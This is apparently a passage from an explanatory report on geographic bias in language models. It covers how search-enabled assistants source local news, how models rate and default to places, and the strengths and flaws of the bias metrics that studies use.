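If 80% of the cafés a model names are real, a named café that is missing from the map has only a 17% chance of being real in a city where the map includes 95% of cafés. The chance rises to 71% in a city where the map includes 40%. A checker that rejected every unlisted café would usually be right in the first city but usually wrong in the second.

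A conflicting entry is stronger evidence, but only for relations that allow a single answer. A person has one date of birth, so if the graph gives a different date, either the claim or the graph is wrong. A person can have many influences and a street can have many cafés, so a different entry doesn't contradict the claim. An entry can also be out of date, since a café may close years before a volunteer removes it from the map.

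A checker can often estimate coverage before relying on a missing entry as evidence. If a council lists 40 schools and the map shows 12 of them, the map covers about 30% of the town's schools. A school's absence from the map is then very weak evidence that a model invented it.

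## Assistants that search the web: whose sources they use

When developers connect a model to a map or a statistical database, they choose the reference in advance, but an assistant that searches the web selects new sources for each question. Its answer may be well cited and still use no local sources.

### From a question to a cited page

Suppose someone in Lima asks an assistant, in Spanish, why a hospital in Arequipa has closed. If the assistant doesn't search the web, its answer depends on training data, which may contain little about Arequipa. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems that searched for every question (GPT-4o mini and Perplexity Sonar) and two that let the model decide whether to search (Grok 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku).

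The model then turns the question into one or more search queries. If it writes them in English, Peruvian reports are harder to find. Many assistants send these queries to an existing search engine, which can return only pages in its index. The engine ranks those pages partly by the user's location. If the query comes from an American server with no other location attached, the engine may rank pages as it would for someone in the United States.

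Next, the model picks pages to read from the ranked list, some of which may be off limits. The BBC, for example, restricts AI companies' access to its site, and some companies seem to respect this more than others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, although all the questions came from BBC articles. Finally, the model writes the answer and cites some of the pages. The user sees only this last step, and the links may omit a page that shaped the answer.

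Geographic bias can enter at any of these steps, and outsiders usually can't tell which one caused it. Suzgun and colleagues give four possible reasons why assistants cite so many English-language pages in answers about other regions. There may be more English coverage of the events, the models' training may favour English, search engines may rank English pages higher, or models may phrase their queries in ways that bring up English pages. Telling these causes apart would require access to the companies' systems.

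### News about nine Latin American countries

Kerche and colleagues compared the four models with Google, Bing and Yahoo on news about Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti. They drew the news from GDELT, a database that groups worldwide news coverage into events. For each country, they took the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned events with at least five mentions, then removed those that didn't properly concern the country, which left 1,901 events in total. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the events date from 29 April to 29 May 2025 and the models are about as old, so the results may not describe current assistants.

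GPT-4o mini wrote one question about each event, of the kind people type into a search box, and translated it into Portuguese for Brazil, French for Haiti and Spanish for the other countries. Most Haitians mainly speak Haitian Creole, so the French questions poorly represent what they would ask. The researchers then varied the language and the user's location. A "local" asks in the local language from the country concerned, a "tourist" asks in English from that country, a "diaspora" user asks in the local language from the United States, and a "foreigner" asks in English from the United States. The researchers sent 49,207 requests.

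The comparison used the first ten results from the search engines and every page the models retrieved, whether or not the answer cited it. For GPT-4o mini, only the cited pages were available, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

Kerche and colleagues first assigned each site to a country by its address, so a site ending in .br counted as Brazilian. For addresses such as .com, they used the country in the registration record or, failing that, the country with the most visitors. They then classified by hand the 500 most common news sites, which accounted for 84.3% of the news sources. The rest are mostly small sites, and registration records could easily misplace some of them. For example, a Peruvian newspaper that registered its .com address through an American company might count as American.

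An outlet counted as domestic if its country matched the one assigned to the event, but some events are only loosely connected to their assigned country. Five of the paper's eight sample events took place mainly elsewhere. One "Mexican" event is a weekend festival in the Quad Cities, on the border of Iowa and Illinois, and one "Venezuelan" event is a US Supreme Court case about Venezuelan migrants. An American newspaper is the local source for both. The true share of local reporting is therefore probably higher than the published figures. The comparison between systems is more reliable because they all received the same questions.

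### Less local news for local users

For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. All four models returned a smaller share. The table shows the difference from the average search engine, in percentage points:

| | Local | Diaspora | Tourist | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 | −4.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 | +1.5 | +5.9 | +3.4 |
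| Grok 3 | −9.5 | +2.1 | −7.6 | −2.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +1.8 |

(Claude's tourist and foreigner results and GPT-4o mini's diaspora result could be due to chance.)

The loss is consistent only for local users, apparently because search engines respond more to location than the models do. Perplexity didn't appear to adjust its results to the user's location at all, so local and diaspora users asking the same question in Spanish should have received about the same share of domestic news. But its shortfall was 11.6 points for locals and 1.5 for the diaspora, so the search engines must have given people inside the country about 10 points more domestic news than people in the United States. By the same arithmetic, Grok's share also hardly changed with location, and GPT-4o mini's rose about half as much as the search engines' did. The researchers gave every model the user's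 country, so using that setting better might recover much of the lost local news.

The results also depend on the search engine. Google returned the least domestic news of the three, and GPT-4o mini's shortfall for local users was no longer statistically significant when compared with Google alone. In Peru, Google's domestic share differed from the other engines' by more than 20 percentage points, more than any gap in the table. Only Brazil and Argentina had an average domestic share above 50% on every system. The share tended to be higher in countries with more registered websites, so some of the shortage comes from how much each country publishes online.

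Kerche and colleagues also measured how varied the outlets were. Pick two answers at random, then one news outlet from each. If the chance that they are the same outlet is 1 in 50, the "effective number" of outlets is 50. For questions about a single country, the results were:

| | Local | Foreigner |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 |
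| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 |

(Claude was unavailable in four of the nine countries and Bing in Brazil, so their figures cover fewer events.)

For people asking in English from the United States, every model drew on far fewer outlets than any search engine. For local users, Grok and Claude returned more varied outlets than Google but less varied ones than Bing. More variety doesn't guarantee more local reporting. Grok had the most varied outlets of the four models for local users, but its domestic share was 9.5 points below the search engines'.

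### Whether local sources give better answers

These results cover only the sources the assistants used, so they don't show that local users received worse information. Local sources aren't necessarily more accurate than foreign ones. Where the state controls the press, domestic outlets may repeat the government's version of events, while a foreign news agency may have its own reporter there. Kerche and colleagues accept that foreign coverage has value and recommend a balance of local and foreign sources, but they don't specify what share should be local.

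To show harm to accuracy, a study would have to check the answers against an independent reference. It could give one model the same questions twice, once with only local pages and once with only foreign ones. If the answers were right 90% of the time with local pages and 85% with foreign ones, detecting the difference would take about 680 questions with each kind of page. Comparing ordinary products would be much harder. At those rates, an 11.6-point fall in the share of local pages would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points, and detecting this would take more than 50,000 questions per product. Accuracy could also fall further on details that only local outlets report, such as which wards of a hospital have closed, without much effect on the average. Showing harm to publishers would require different evidence, such as a fall in visits to domestic news sites as readers switch to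 assistants.

Suzgun and colleagues come closer to measuring harm because they scored the answers. For 14 days in February 2026, they generated multiple-choice questions from each day's articles on six regional BBC services, in six languages, and asked six assistants to answer them. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services but only 79.3% for Hindi, the worst language for every assistant. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes one question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. BBC Hindi gave 7%, but a model found a figure of 10–12% on an English-language industry site and answered 10%.

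The Hindi gap seems to come from search rather than missing knowledge. With search off, accuracy on the Hindi questions was already near 60%, about as high as the best no-search results on the American questions. Turning search on helped less in Hindi than in any other language. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that local-language searches tended to work best for several regions.

It is less clear how many of the Hindi answers marked wrong were false. The scoring accepted only what the BBC article stated, so an assistant could be marked wrong for finding a different but accurate figure. One article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, and the scoring rejected the standard figure of 4,096 km. The requests also came from American servers, which may have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, and the assistants did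 worse on these in every region, but this difference in topics accounts for only part of the gap.

English Wikipedia was the most-cited site in answers to the Hindi questions. This is limited evidence of a preference for English, because the site received only 3.1% of the citations, compared with 2.2% for the Hindi news site Aaj Tak, and citations to Hindi journalism may be spread over many smaller sites. The total share of Hindi-language citations would be more informative.

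Restricting an assistant to reliable sources could make local coverage worse if the list of reliable sources covers some places better than others. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, the pages that GPT-5 cited supported 86% of its statements on health claims and 83% on local claims. When only sources with a good credibility rating were counted, the figures were 82% and 64%. Sources with a poor rating supported only 3% of the statements on local claims, so most of the drop for local claims probably comes from unrated sites. The ratings came largely from a list of about 8,000 sites, which can't include every regional newspaper. An assistant that used only sites with a good rating would exclude good local outlets that are unrated.

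### Search and knowledge of national cultures

Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, tested whether outside sources make a model more familiar with national cultures. They compared Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own with a version that searched the web with Google and another that searched a collection of about 468,000 short texts on culture.

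The first test had about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday life in ten countries. Web search raised accuracy on Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. When asked for the country's most popular sports team, the model chose Real Madrid without search, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club. The special collection raised accuracy on Ethiopia to 62.9% at best. It lacked many relevant facts and had its own geographic skew. In two of its four sources, about a fifth to a quarter of the entries concerned the United States.

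Web search made the model worse at avoiding stereotypes. About 4,600 questions each gave a single trait of a person and asked for the person's nationality. For example, one asked whether "a fighter" was Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. The right response was always to be unsure, but the model chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with web search than without it.

In a third test, nine people from each of the ten countries rated stories the model had set in their country. Neither kind of search significantly improved their ratings of how culturally informed the stories were.

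These results are compatible because sources affect the tasks differently. A page about Ethiopian football supplies a fact that the model lacks. No page can reveal the nationality of an unknown fighter, but a page that links one nationality with fighting makes a wrong option look well supported. The special collection contained nearly 7,000 stereotypes but did much less damage on this test, possibly because its entries explicitly called them stereotypes, whereas web pages often present them as facts.

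A good story needs more than correct details. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe a story about a meal in Mexico that named many more dishes and games when the model had sources. They distinguish this kind of knowledge from cultural fluency, the ability to write like someone who has lived in the culture. The model with web search sometimes summarised what it had found instead of telling a story, and raters marked it down for this, so the ratings may understate what search added. A newer model might avoid summarising, since the study used only small models from 2024. Better writing would not solve the problem with stereotypes, because the misleading pages would still be on the web.

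### News answers in 18 countries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a larger test of news answers, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked in its own language and requested that the assistants use its own reporting where possible. Journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant fault in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing, which had significant faults in 31% of answers, such as claims that the cited page didn't support.

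The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) states that this happens "regardless of language or territory". Every broadcaster found many faults, but the share of answers with a significant fault ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 sets of about 120 answers (the Finnish broadcaster judged two languages). Chance alone would produce a range of perhaps 18 points among sets of this size, so the 41-point range probably reflects real differences of some kind.

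Those differences may have little to do with country or language. Each broadcaster's journalists judged its set of answers, and some may have been stricter than others. Some broadcasters' websites may also be easier for assistants to find and read. According to the full report, which is more careful than the press release, the study was not designed to compare countries or languages. No broadcaster from Africa, Latin America, or South or East Asia took part.

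Answers in English were significantly less likely than those in other languages to have no source links, a difference that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Georgia's public broadcaster also reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries, even though it had asked for its own reporting.

Another of the report's examples is less convincing. When the broadcasters asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT named the European Union. The EBU presents this as a sign that location or language may influence the facts people get. But the answers came from different assistants with instructions to use different broadcasters' reporting, and either difference could explain the contrast.

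Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant fault, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The number of hosts was settled years in advance, but early death tolls are often revised, so an assistant that relies on last week's report can give an outdated figure even when its answer is well sourced.

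### Answers that change over time

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes gave old figures or policies as current, and in a handful of cases they clearly gave inconsistent answers to the same question. One model stopped giving a coherent answer. Several also described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, so someone in Scotland might have received the English rule.

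An assistant that passes a check may therefore fail it later. The facts may change, the search may return different pages, or the company may update the model. Even if none of these things happen, the model may give a different answer by chance.

Repeating the question reduces the uncertainty but can't remove it. If an assistant has the same chance of error every day, one right answer is compatible with an error rate as high as 95%, using a 95% confidence limit. Right answers on all 70 days of a ten-week test lower that limit to about 4%. Even the 4% limit is optimistic, because errors tend to follow changes in the facts. An assistant could be right for 70 days about who qualifies for a benefit and wrong on the 71st, when new rules take effect.

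An assistant's average accuracy can stay stable even if its individual answers change. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the overall accuracy of the three best assistants typically varied by 1 to 2 points from day to day. But each day had new questions, so we can't tell from these figures whether an assistant would answer the same question correctly twice.

Assistants may also repeat a false claim after a reliable source has corrected it. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and reported in August that multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles about it. An assistant may fail to find a new article, or may find it among many older pages that repeat the false claim. A checker therefore has to ask again after a correction appears to see whether the assistant uses it.

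The repeat check should also use the language and location of the people who will rely on the answer. For the question about the hospital in Arequipa, this means asking in Spanish from Peru. Saving the date, model version and cited pages with each answer makes it easier to tell whether a different answer came from new facts, new sources or a new model.

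## Scores that models give to places

People also ask models to judge places, such as which neighbourhood is safest or which country has the friendliest people. Ratings make these judgements easy to test. A checker can use a census to verify a model's rating of population density, but not its rating of how likeable people are.

### Ratings of 2,000 locations

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of rating in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*. They picked 2,000 populated locations around the world and described each by its coordinates, its address and a list of nearby places. The entry for a building in Manhattan, for instance, listed Columbus Circle as 0.7 km to the north. The model rated each location from 0.0 to 9.9, relative to every other populated place on Earth. GPT-4 Turbo gave the Manhattan location 9.5 for population density.

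Six topics had real data: population density, infant mortality, night-time light, built-up land, temperature and rainfall. A rating such as 8.3 had no defined meaning, so the researchers compared only how the ratings and the data ordered the locations. They used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Rating every location two points too high therefore does not lower a model's ρ.

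GPT-4 Turbo's correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, and those of Llama 2 70B, the weakest of the five models, ranged from 0.41 to 0.68. The models tended to rank African and Indian locations too low for population density, even though they could give the populations of those areas when prompted directly.

Manvi and colleagues then asked models to rate residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. The lowest ratings were mainly in Africa, South Asia and parts of the Middle East. Infant survival, which the researchers used as a stand-in for living conditions, had a correlation with the ratings of 0.50 to 0.67 for Gemini Pro and 0.10 to 0.47 for GPT-4 Turbo. As a control, they also asked about things that barely vary by place, such as residents' body temperature. The models showed little agreement about which places should rank highly on these control questions.

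### When a link with wealth is an error

This test uses infant mortality to check models for both accuracy and bias. More infants die in places with poor living conditions, so a model should rank those places high for infant mortality, and GPT-4 Turbo's correlation of 0.83 is evidence of accuracy. If a model put places in the same order when rating people's morality, a correlation of that size would be strong evidence of bias.

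Bias is harder to identify in ratings of night-time light, because richer places are usually brighter and accurate ratings will therefore also correlate with wealth. If the true correlation between light and wealth is 0.5, a model whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 may be exactly right, while one at 0.8 exaggerates how dark poor places are. Comparing the ratings with measured light would show whether they are accurate.

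For the subjective topics, Manvi and colleagues assume that an unbiased model would rate every place the same, rate places at random or refuse. This is reasonable for attractiveness, but many questions about places have partly measurable answers. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes research in which ChatGPT favoured wealthier, Western regions on questions ranging from where people are more beautiful to which country is safer. Homicide rates partly measure safety, so some of that preference may be correct. Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio* (2026) reports that, in the same research, ChatGPT rated San Antonio as less educated than other cities and smellier than all but eight. Official statistics could confirm or refute only the education rating.

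### The bias score and what it misses

To compare models on the subjective topics, Manvi and colleagues calculate

B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD (mean absolute deviation) is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. On morality, Gemini Pro answered every question, with a correlation of 0.63 and an MAD of 1.23, so its score was about 0.77, the highest in the study. Gemini Pro averaged 0.54 over the five topics, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.10.

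The deviation can matter more than the order. Suppose one model rates three towns 2, 5 and 8, and another rates them 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. Both put the towns in the same order, but the second model's score is 30 times smaller. Someone reading the ratings would hardly notice the second model's preference, but a program that chose the highest-rated town would pick the same one with either model.

Refusals also lower the score sharply. Mixtral 8x7B answered only 67% of the questions about intelligence, which cut its score from 0.42 to 0.19 without making its ratings any fairer. The score measures only bias that correlates with living conditions, so a model that rated the people of one rich country and one poor country as immoral, and everyone else equally, could score close to zero.

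### GeoDecisions

*Seeing Is Locating* (November 2026) repeats the test with six decision models. These models assign a probability to each label in a fixed set instead of writing text. The paper's benchmark, GeoDecisions, uses the same 2,000 locations. The labels are the 100 possible ratings, and the model's rating is their average weighted by probability. If a model gives 4.0 and 6.0 a 50% chance each, its rating is 5.0.

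The table compares the six models with two from 2023. A positive score means higher ratings for places where more infants survive. (The paper uses the opposite sign.)

| | Intelligence | Morality | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemini Pro (2023) | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GLiDE-27B | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| pplx-decider-v1.2 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
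| Jev-1.14 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Sieve-31B-v3 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| KnowLine-31B-Gen1 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

GPT-6 Luna looks almost unbiased, mainly because it rates nearly every place about 5.0. In a follow-up on intelligence that used 500 of the locations and showed the model only the address, its ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with infant survival, a deviation of 0.10 and an answer rate of 88%, which gives a score of about 0.05. Jev-1.14 had a correlation of 0.90 and a deviation of 0.70, and it answered every time, so it scored 0.63. That is more than ten times GPT-6 Luna's score, although the correlation is only about one and a half times as high.

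GPT-4 Turbo's score is very low partly because the 2024 scores use each model's single most probable rating, which hides small preferences. With a probability-weighted average, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation on intelligence rises from 0.22 to 0.59 and its score rises from 0.01 to about 0.04, close to GPT-6 Luna's.

Hiding the place name would not solve the problem, because Jev-1.14's intelligence ratings still had a correlation of 0.75 with infant survival when it was given only coordinates. Rewording the prompt also made little difference to Jev-1.14. GPT-6 Luna's ratings stayed correlated with infant survival under almost every wording too, so its low score probably doesn't come from training against the published test.

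Most of the bias on intelligence was already in the general models that developers built the decision models from. Gemma 4, the basis of KnowLine and Sieve, scored 0.73 on intelligence. But it showed almost no bias on attractiveness, where KnowLine and Sieve both scored 0.33, so the extra training can add bias.

### Forced choices between regions

Another way to look for favouritism is to make a model choose between two places. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), published in January, gave ten models 100 such prompts, once each. One described two equally good football teams, from Spain and India, and asked which would win. The sample prompts all end with an instruction to answer in a single word. A model's score was

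10 × (prompts − neutral answers) / prompts

An answer is neutral if the model declines to choose or treats both options as equal. GPT-3.5 chose a side 95 times out of 100 and scored 9.5, the worst result. GPT-4o scored 5.8, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score, 2.5. The tests date from July to September 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

The formula doesn't account for which region the model chose. A model that flipped a fair coin for every prompt would score 10, the maximum, despite having no preference. A model that refused 75 prompts and picked the richer country in the other 25 would tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one prompt, airport security stops Ali from Pakistan and William from the UK, and the model has to say whose bag held harmless objects. The formula counts both answers as equally biased.

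The score measures how willing a model is to make an unjustified choice when told to. A neutral answer such as "Neither" would also fit in a single word. This willingness is useful to know about in a model that screens job applicants. However, calling the result regional bias is misleading. A test of regional preference would have to count how often the model chooses each region, repeat each prompt and swap the order of the options.

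In an informal experiment, Manvi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to go to Africa or Europe for various purposes, allowed only those two answers, and counted how often it chose each. It chose Africa all 30 times for safaris, wildlife and deserts, and Europe all 50 times for meeting likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people. The prompt always named Africa first, but the safari, wildlife and desert answers show that the model wasn't simply picking the second option.

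The research that Oxford described, *The silicon gaze* by Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), applied the same idea on a far larger scale, with 20.3 million queries about countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. According to *When Models Map the World* (2026), the model was GPT-4o-mini, which had to pick one of two places each time. That many comparisons can produce a detailed ranking, but they don't necessarily show how strong each preference is. If a model always gives its most likely answer, it will pick the same city every time whether its preference for that city is 51% or 100%.

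Axios also quotes a reply to the study, according to which ChatGPT is designed to be objective by default. This could be true of ordinary conversations, where the model may decline to choose, even if forced choices reveal a preference. But Manvi and colleagues found a similar pattern without forcing a choice. They asked GPT-3.5 to list countries for someone who wanted, for example, warm neighbours or a loving spouse. The countries it named had a median infant mortality rate of 3.15 deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 14 for those it left out.

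### When the prompt mentions a location

Many products tell the model where the user is, so that a question about the weather gets a local answer. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested whether this also changes answers to prompts unrelated to location. They combined 100 open-ended prompts with each of 193 countries, giving 19,300 requests per setting. The country appeared in a short user profile above the prompt, in the system instructions, or in both. They call it leakage when an answer refers to the user's country and the prompt didn't ask for that.

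When Qwen3-8B had to write a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, it compared time to a tide in Kiribati. The share of answers with leakage was:

| | Profile | System instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

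(Llama's 22.3% is uncertain, because the paper also gives a count of 1,714 answers, which is only 8.9% of 19,300.)

Col and Chan emphasise that Llama's highest rate is 793 times its 0.04% rate with no location. That baseline is low partly because an answer counted only if it named the one country assigned to the request. If a model mentioned some country in 8% of its answers, spread evenly over all 193, it would match the assigned one 0.04% of the time. So the baseline doesn't measure how often the model would have mentioned a different place anyway. For example, a film plot set in Sydney for an Australian user might otherwise have been set in Los Angeles.

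Some of the leakage may also come from the system instructions. One version included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which encourages specific details, and the user's country was the only personal detail available.

The program that detected leakage searched for the country's name or any word in that name longer than three letters. It would miss an answer that mentioned Sydney but not Australia, and it could flag "islands" for a user in the Solomon Islands. False matches like this may partly explain why Oceania had above-average leakage in all five models.

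Llama still leaked in up to 2.9% of answers when the profile gave the location as "Unknown". Col and Chan take this as evidence that the profile's format has its own effect, and they quote answers that treat "Unknown" as a real place. But they counted any answer containing the word "unknown", which is common in ordinary writing. They don't report how often it appears when there is no profile, which would be the right comparison.

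Leakage had no significant link with GDP per person, so it doesn't follow the same pattern as the ratings. It isn't always a fault, since someone in Kiribati might like a metaphor about the local tide. The problem is that users may not know that the product passed on their location or that the location changed the answer.

Naming a place can also change how a model rates a picture, and a famous name can lower the rating as well as raise it. In *UrbanFeel* (2025), GPT-4o's wealth ratings of street scenes fell sharply when the researchers labelled the scenes as Paris or Milan, sometimes below those for Cape Town. The suggested explanation is that an ordinary street falls short of what the model associates with Paris.

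A model's ratings of street pictures could be checked against human ratings, but people in different countries may see the same street differently. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) found that telling a model whose viewpoint to adopt changed its ratings, most of all for wealth and safety. These changes rarely matched the real differences between raters from different countries.

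### Whether errors form a spatial pattern

Besides ratings, a model's accuracy can vary by place. When a model classifies photos or answers factual questions about different locations, a checker can mark each answer right or wrong and look for clusters of errors. *GeoBs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces scores for detecting such patterns. The method takes all the marks within a circle around a chosen point and divides the circle into patches. Square patches test for differences at a particular scale, rings test whether accuracy changes with distance from the centre, and wedges test whether it depends on direction.

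The score for one circle is

SRE = Σ (nₖ / n) × D(pₖ, p)

where n is the number of marks in the circle, nₖ is the number in patch k, and Σ means adding up over all patches. SRE stands for spatial relative entropy. The shares of right and wrong marks are p in the whole circle and pₖ in the patch. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two are. If r is the share of right marks in the circle and rₖ the share in the patch, then

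D = rₖ × ln(rₖ / r) + (1 − rₖ) × ln((1 − rₖ) / (1 − r))

D is zero if the patch has the same accuracy as the whole circle. An overall score averages the results of many circles.

Four invented towns lie at the corners of a square, and a model answers 100 questions about each. It gets 90% right for Arvel in the north-west, 70% for Bresk in the north-east, 50% for Corin in the south-west and 30% for Dunmar in the south-east. Its accuracy over the whole circle is 60%. If the patches are the northern and southern halves, accuracy is 80% in the north, where D is 0.092, and 40% in the south, where D is 0.081. Each half has half of the marks, so the score is the average of the two D values, about 0.086.

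The definition in *GeoBs* compares the patch with the circle, as here, but the published algorithm swaps the two, which would give 0.093. The difference is small in this example, but the swapped version would give an infinite score to a patch with no errors inside a circle that has some, unless the software adjusts for it.

As in the photo test of the decision models, the more accurate model's errors can be less evenly spread. On satellite images of Europe, a version of the CROMA model was right 97% of the time and scored 0.25 with square patches. A version of SatMAE was right only 74% of the time but scored 0.03.

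Part of any such score is due to chance, because small patches differ a little even if errors fall at random. *Seeing Is Locating* corrects for this by shuffling the marks between locations, recalculating the score and subtracting the result from the original score. For four decision models on one set of species photos, this reduced the scores from about 0.010 to between 0.002 and 0.003, so most of each original score was due to chance.

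The paper also corrects three faults in the GeoBS software, one of which made the program look up the wrong data points. If Wang and colleagues used the same software, their results need recalculating.

### How redrawing a boundary changes the gap

The four towns give very different results depending on how a researcher groups them:

| Grouping | Accuracy of each group | Largest gap | SRE |
|---|---|---|---|
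| North and south | 80%, 40% | 40 points | 0.086 |
| West and east | 70%, 50% | 20 points | 0.021 |
| Arvel with Dunmar, Bresk with Corin | 60%, 60% | none | 0 |
| Each town separately | 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% | 60 points | 0.113 |

The model's answers are identical in every row. A result calculated for areas depends on where their boundaries are drawn, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. A national border or a language area could easily produce the third grouping, even though it may look contrived.

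Real studies have the same problem. The news experiment by Coelho and colleagues counted Asia-Pacific as part of the Global North. If it had counted the region as part of the Global South, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have looked more biased and GPT-4o less biased. With Wikipedia, the gap between North and South would have grown from 29 to 34.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shrunk from 19 to 14.5 points for GPT-4o.

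The score also depends on the size of the areas. In a test by Wang and colleagues on satellite images, one model's score was 20.3 with squares about 32 km wide and 7.0 with squares about 160 km wide. Larger squares average out local differences and contain less noise, so the two scores aren't comparable.

Choosing the boundaries before seeing the results prevents a researcher from picking the grouping with the most striking gap. Publishing the result for each location lets others try different groupings. Manvi and colleagues avoided regional borders altogether by correlating ratings with conditions at 2,000 separate points, but the real data in the GeoDecisions version still describe areas about 25 km across. Bias can exist on a smaller scale than that. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the residents of Oakland, California, as less intelligent than those of much wealthier Palo Alto, and a single average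 for the United States, or even for California, would have hidden the difference.

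## Questions with many acceptable answers: default places and contested facts

GPT-5.1 named Japan in 168 of 200 replies to "Name a country, please.", but most often named Canada when Janowicz and colleagues changed the wording to "Please name a country." Each reply is correct, so the skew shows only in the whole set. The model named only these two of the world's nearly 200 countries until the researchers raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.

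The same difficulty arises with any request that has many acceptable answers, such as one for a holiday destination, a story setting or a picture of a city. Before calling the answers biased, a checker has to decide how varied they should be and how often each should appear.

### Which places models name by default

GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 replies, while GPT-5 named it four times and mostly named Japan, so both models had strong but different defaults. People who ask their friends where to travel will probably hear several suggestions, but those who ask the same model may all get the same few, and each may think the answer was personal. Janowicz and colleagues mention overtourism as one possible result.

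*Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026) tested 11 models for default answers across 297 kinds of place. All 11 consistently named the San Diego Zoo as their example of a zoo, ten named the Everglades as a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris as a city. Across all the categories, the answers leaned towards the United States and the West. GPT-3.5 gave a wider range of answers than later GPT models.

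A model may fall back on a default even when it can produce other options. The image models in *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) drew both Boston and Juneau, Alaska, correctly, but when the prompt included only "USA", they produced a stereotypical big-city scene. Defaults also occur within countries. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a participant from Karnataka, in southern India, found that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. A check that only counts which countries appear would miss this, because every picture shows India.

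Janowicz and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a default by the lowest temperature at which some other answer appears more often than a chosen minimum. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and the minimum is 1%. If the default has a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1, the other answer reaches 1% at a temperature of about 0.18. If the default has a probability of 98%, the temperature has to rise to about 0.85. This temperature indicates how far the default leads the other answers, but not how many other answers there are.

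### The effective number of places

Ecologists measure the diversity of species in a forest with the Hill number. *Operationalizing Geographic Diversity for the Evaluation of AI-Generated Content* applies the same idea to places. If pᵢ is the share of outputs that name place i, then

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order, q, sets how much common places count compared with rare ones. Order 0 counts the different places. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Order 2 gives 1/Σ pᵢ², the same measure that Kerche and colleagues used for news outlets. If a model names ten places equally often, the result is 10 at every order.

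For GPT-5.1's replies, the results are:

| Prompt | Replies | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Name a country, please." | 168 and 32 | 2 | 1.55 | 1.37 |
| "Please name a country." | 104 and 96 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

(The 32 and 96 assume that every other reply named the second country, since no third one appeared at this temperature.)

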